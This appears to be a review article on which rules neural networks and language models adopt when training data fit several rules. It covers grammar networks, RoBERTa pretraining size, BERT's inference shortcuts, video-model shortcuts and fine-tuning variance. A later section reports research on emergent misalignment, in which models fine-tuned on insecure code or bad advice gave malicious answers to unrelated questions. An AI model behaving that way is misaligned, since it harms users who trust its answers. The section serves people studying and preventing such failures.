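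Most studies score the question task by checking only whether the first word is right. When DuSell and Cotterell checked the whole question, these networks had only a 0.5% chance of producing the structural answer and an 11.2% chance of producing the word-order answer. They usually produced something that fitted neither rule. A network can choose the right auxiliary without being able to form the question. Larger networks with longer training may do better, but checking only the first word would not show whether they can form the whole question.

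DuSell and Cotterell also changed the architecture, replacing one attention layer with a stack. This form of memory returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. With a stack that can keep several possible readings of a sentence open at once, the chance of a fully correct question rose to 32% on the same ambiguous data. The tendency to follow structure therefore depends on the architecture as well as the sentences.

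### From artificial grammars to natural text

The thresholds of five, 20 and 50 structures come from sentences built with a 72-word vocabulary and a few hand-written grammar rules. Natural text has far more structures, but some are very common and many are rare, so the number of distinct structures may be a poor measure of its diversity. Natural text also contains occasional questions and examples of agreement that fit only the structural rule. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger networks or for training on many tasks at once.

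*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) proposes a test of the role of such evidence, using Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese. A program analyses the grammar of each sentence and separates those that support only the structural rule from those that fit both rules. One training set leaves out the first kind. The other replaces some ambiguous sentences with sentences of the first kind, keeping the total amount of text the same. Comparing networks trained on the two sets tests the effect of counterexamples separately from that of more text. Varying the number of structures among the added sentences would also test the effect of diversity.

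## Language models: large pretraining sets and small fine-tuning sets

The grammar networks started from random weights and trained only on sentences made for one task. Most language models instead train in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large collection of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

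Pretraining determines which features of a sentence the model can already extract when fine-tuning starts, and so how available those features are. In terms of the coloured-digit theory, pretraining leaves less of the intended rule to learn. The fine-tuning set then provides evidence about which features predict the labels. If several features predict them equally well, the one the model uses depends on the biases it acquired in pretraining.

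### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured the two effects separately. They pretrained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, training three models at each size. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on about 30 billion words.

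Every model was fine-tuned on 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. A model could fit these labels either by looking for "the" or by finding the main verb and checking its form. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties.

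Control tasks, in which only one feature predicted the label, tested whether the models could use each feature at all. They could use most features even after little pretraining, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two linguistic features, including whether a sentence contains an adjective. Models needed much more pretraining to prefer the linguistic features than to extract them. When both a linguistic and a surface feature fitted the labels, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words still mostly followed the surface rule.

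The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule, keeping the set the same size.

| Words in pretraining | Preference without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
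| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often linguistic, but surface much of the time | Already changing at 0% |

Each fine-tuning set had about 10,000 sentences, so a rate of 0.1% means about ten counterexamples. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, ten were enough for the public RoBERTa, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on its pretraining as well as on the fine-tuning set.

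The preference also varied with the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but it was hard to train them not to rely on capitalisation. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the", although that word predicted every training label.

The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words also changed the sources of the text. The public model trained on news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books, while the others had only Wikipedia and books. The researchers also allowed smaller networks for the smaller sets. The trend among the other models is therefore better evidence that quantity matters, though network size may contribute there too.

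### Word overlap in inference tasks

A similar gap between what a model can extract and what it uses appears in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models trained on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 sentence pairs. They suspected that the models answered "yes" whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second. This rule gives the right answer when the models judge whether "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

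In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. But 133 of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, that a negation in the first sentence means the answer is "no". That leaves 128 clear counterexamples, or about one training pair in 3,000.

McCoy and colleagues tested the models on 30,000 new pairs generated from 30 templates. Half of the pairs contradict the overlap rule or a narrower version of it. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and was almost always right on the new pairs that fit these rules. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, and 49% on pairs whose second sentence was an if-clause from the first. Human volunteers averaged 76% on a sample of the new pairs, but they did equally well whether or not the overlap rule gave the right answer.

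BERT could probably tell subjects from objects. In earlier tests it had been good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use this knowledge for inference.

Adding 30,000 pairs built from the same templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set, largely fixed BERT's failures without lowering its accuracy on MNLI. Two of the other three models tested became less accurate on MNLI. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, the improvement only partly carried over to them. For example, if the only passive sentences in the added data were ones that don't imply the second sentence, BERT scored 0% on passives that do. The counterexamples had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, which was to answer "no" to any passive.

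### One hundred copies of the same model

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all starting from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples varied. Each copy was about 84% accurate in distribution, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. The table gives their accuracy on sentence pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second does not follow from the first.

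| Kind of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Fine-tuning on nearly 400,000 pairs therefore made the copies agree on in-distribution examples but not on these constructions, about which the set contains very little evidence. The copies also agreed on passives, but almost always on the wrong answer.

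*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that these copies fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure to some extent and one that largely ignores word order. The groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training on more pairs of the same kind might therefore leave a copy in the basin it first reached.

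Larger models can vary more between fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large, fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error across runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Correcting for the limited size of the test set reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08 points. These runs varied on in-distribution test data, whereas the copies trained on MNLI had agreed closely on theirs.

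### Newer models on inference tasks

Newer language models can answer inference questions without fine-tuning on MNLI, so they need not learn that set's shortcuts in the same way. Pretraining may still have exposed them to similar patterns, or to the test questions themselves. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests models on sentences with all the nouns or all the verbs removed. The table gives the share of each model's above-chance accuracy that remained. RTE is another inference test. If a large share remains, the other words may reveal the answer, or the model may have memorised the question.

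| Model | MNLI accuracy | Share kept without nouns | Share kept without verbs | RTE accuracy | Share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 81% | 70.8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% | 80.1% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% | 88.5% | 37% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% | 85.6% | 17% |

On MNLI, the newer models lost more than the fine-tuned RoBERTa when words were removed, which suggests that they depended less on leftover cues. On RTE, two of the three lost less than RoBERTa when nouns were removed. The comparison also depends on the scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% on MNLI after correcting for its bias towards one answer, but would have kept only 22% by plain accuracy, the measure used for RoBERTa. The newer models did not improve consistently across the two tests, and removing words does not test whether a model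 can handle a swapped subject and object.

### Supplying the intended rule in words

A designer who knows the intended rule can also state it to the model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found that models often generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. But a rule in the prompt helps only while it is there. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a statement of the rule during fine-tuning and tested the model without the statement.

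The simplest task has 200 training examples, each with two input numbers. The first is 2 less than the answer and the second is 2 more, so the inputs 3 and 7 give 5. A model can get every training example right by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. The test inputs are pairs on which these rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first rule's answer on 65.3% of these tests and the second rule's answer on 34.7%.

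The method uses each example in three forms: on its own, with a correct statement such as "focus on the first parameter", and with a misleading one. Training minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the three forms, and λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign rewards a higher loss when the statement is misleading. The model therefore has a reason to treat the two statements differently, although both rules give the right answer on every training example.

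| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy when the first number is intended | When the second is intended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Correct statement added to each example | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both statements in one instruction | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| All three forms, with every loss minimised | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| All three forms, with the minus sign | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. In one, the model diagnosed invented patients from notes, some of which suggested a diagnosis. These suggestions were right 70% of the time in training but misleading in the test. The method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%, but the same model scored 68.2% when the notes did not include the misleading suggestion. At detecting abuse in a set of online comments about gender, a model trained with the method on a tenth of the data did slightly better than one fine-tuned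 in the ordinary way on all of it.

To use the method, a designer must be able to describe both the intended rule and the shortcut. A labelled example such as 17 and 5 giving 19 would also distinguish the two rules, so the statement is most useful when such examples are hard to collect.

### Video models that answer without the video

Often the designer does not know what the shortcut is. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned language models that also take video as input. For each training question, the model had to choose which of several descriptions matched a short clip, for example whether a hand was covering or uncovering an object. To remove easy clues, they first gave the original model each question three times without the clip, shuffling the options, and discarded every question it got right all three times.

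They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on the remaining questions and tested it with and without the video. Perception Test is a separate collection with different videos and differently worded questions.

| Test | Stage | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Same kind of question | After | 89.6% | 49.8% |
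| Perception Test | Before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | After | 61.1% | 38.3% |

On the familiar questions, the model learned both to use the video better and to guess from the text. The clue was probably in the wording of the options, though the researchers did not identify it. Text-only accuracy was already far above chance after training on 1,000 questions and kept rising up to the full 57,000. More data strengthened the shortcut because every sample contained the same regularity. Fine-tuning raised text-only accuracy by at least 20 points in all seven models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion weights.

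The Perception Test result is less clear. Shin and colleagues infer that the model came to use the shortcut in place of some of the video, since text-only accuracy rose while accuracy with the video stayed the same. But discarding the questions that the original model could answer from text had pushed its starting text-only score below chance, so some rise was likely after any retraining. If the questions have three options, as they do in the original collection, guessing would score 33.3%, and most of the rise to 38.3% could be a return to chance. Removing the video also shows only that the model can answer from the text. Pairing the question with the wrong video would show whether the model follows the text or the video when they disagree.

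Their remedy resembles Yunis's blocking method. They record the model's internal signals on questions without video, find the directions that account for 95% of those signals' strength, and prevent fine-tuning from changing how the model responds along them. The models kept nearly all of their gain on familiar questions, and text-only accuracy rose much less. The method doesn't require identifying the shortcut, but it does require knowing that the text alone should not be enough. It also blocks legitimate new uses of the text.

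### Insecure code and bad advice

A small fine-tuning set can also change behaviour far outside its own task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused it too. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as teaching material (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

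Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a model with openly published training data, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using each example once. Another language model judged its answers to 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, and rated about 45% as misaligned. The rate was slightly higher when they used a random 5% of the examples (295), but much lower when they used 1% (59).

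The number of training steps may explain part of that difference. At 16 examples per step, training on 59 examples takes only four steps, so it ends before the step size, which was set to increase over the first ten, reaches its full value. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of steps constant, the 59 with the greatest estimated influence produced most of the full effect, and the 59 with the least produced almost none. The choice of examples in a small set can therefore matter more than the set's size. Different selections of 5% gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%.

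These results come mainly from one model and a few kinds of advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses only fine-tuning sets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to be due to too little data. A few hundred examples were enough for OLMo 3, but the higher minimum is a reasonable precaution when comparing many datasets.

The training examples fit both a narrow rule (give bad career advice) and a broad one (give harmful answers). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more stable and more efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. When they varied the learning-rate schedule for one model and one dataset, no run matched the others' fit to the data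 with much less misalignment.

Wang and colleagues trace the broad rule to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious character makes all the bad answers in the fine-tuning set more likely, which lowers the loss. They found a direction in the model's activations that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

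The model learns the bad behaviour in the examples and applies it too widely. "Overly broad generalisation" describes this better than "shortcut", because the model is not relying on an incidental feature. The two problems share a cause, which is that the training data fit several rules and contain no counterexamples to the unwanted one. Good answers can act as counterexamples. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment almost disappeared.

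### Do larger models keep the general rule?

The effect of fine-tuning a model on insecure code also depends on when pretraining stops. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, applied the same fine-tuning to copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer.

Similar reversals also occurred without fine-tuning. One test consists of a series of addition and subtraction problems whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 scored 81% after pretraining on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady. Small grammar models had also oscillated between rules, but OLMo 3 is much larger and its swings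 continued after trillions of tokens.

A single further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which one the model uses. In a small trial on the same arithmetic test, they continued pretraining on text selected to favour one mechanism, and the model settled on that mechanism.

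This is consistent with the trend that Warstadt and colleagues found, since larger OLMo 3 models and those with more pretraining followed the general rule more often. But the final copy of a model was not always the best. A copy saved at 4.5 trillion tokens, which the researchers chose for its good results on their tests, scored 36.3% on hard science questions after fine-tuning on mathematics. A copy saved at 4.9 trillion tokens, chosen for its poor results, scored 29.8%.

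There is direct evidence that large models' preferences are unstable during pretraining, that their shortcuts strengthen as the fine-tuning set grows, and that narrow data can change their behaviour broadly. The controlled comparison of pretraining sizes used RoBERTa, and the 100 fine-tuned copies were of BERT. Both models have roughly 100 million weights, and the largest pretraining set in the comparison was less than a hundredth the size of OLMo 3's. Wen and colleagues could follow OLMo 3 because its developers publish its training data and the copies saved during training. Outside researchers cannot run the same test on commercial models whose developers keep both private.
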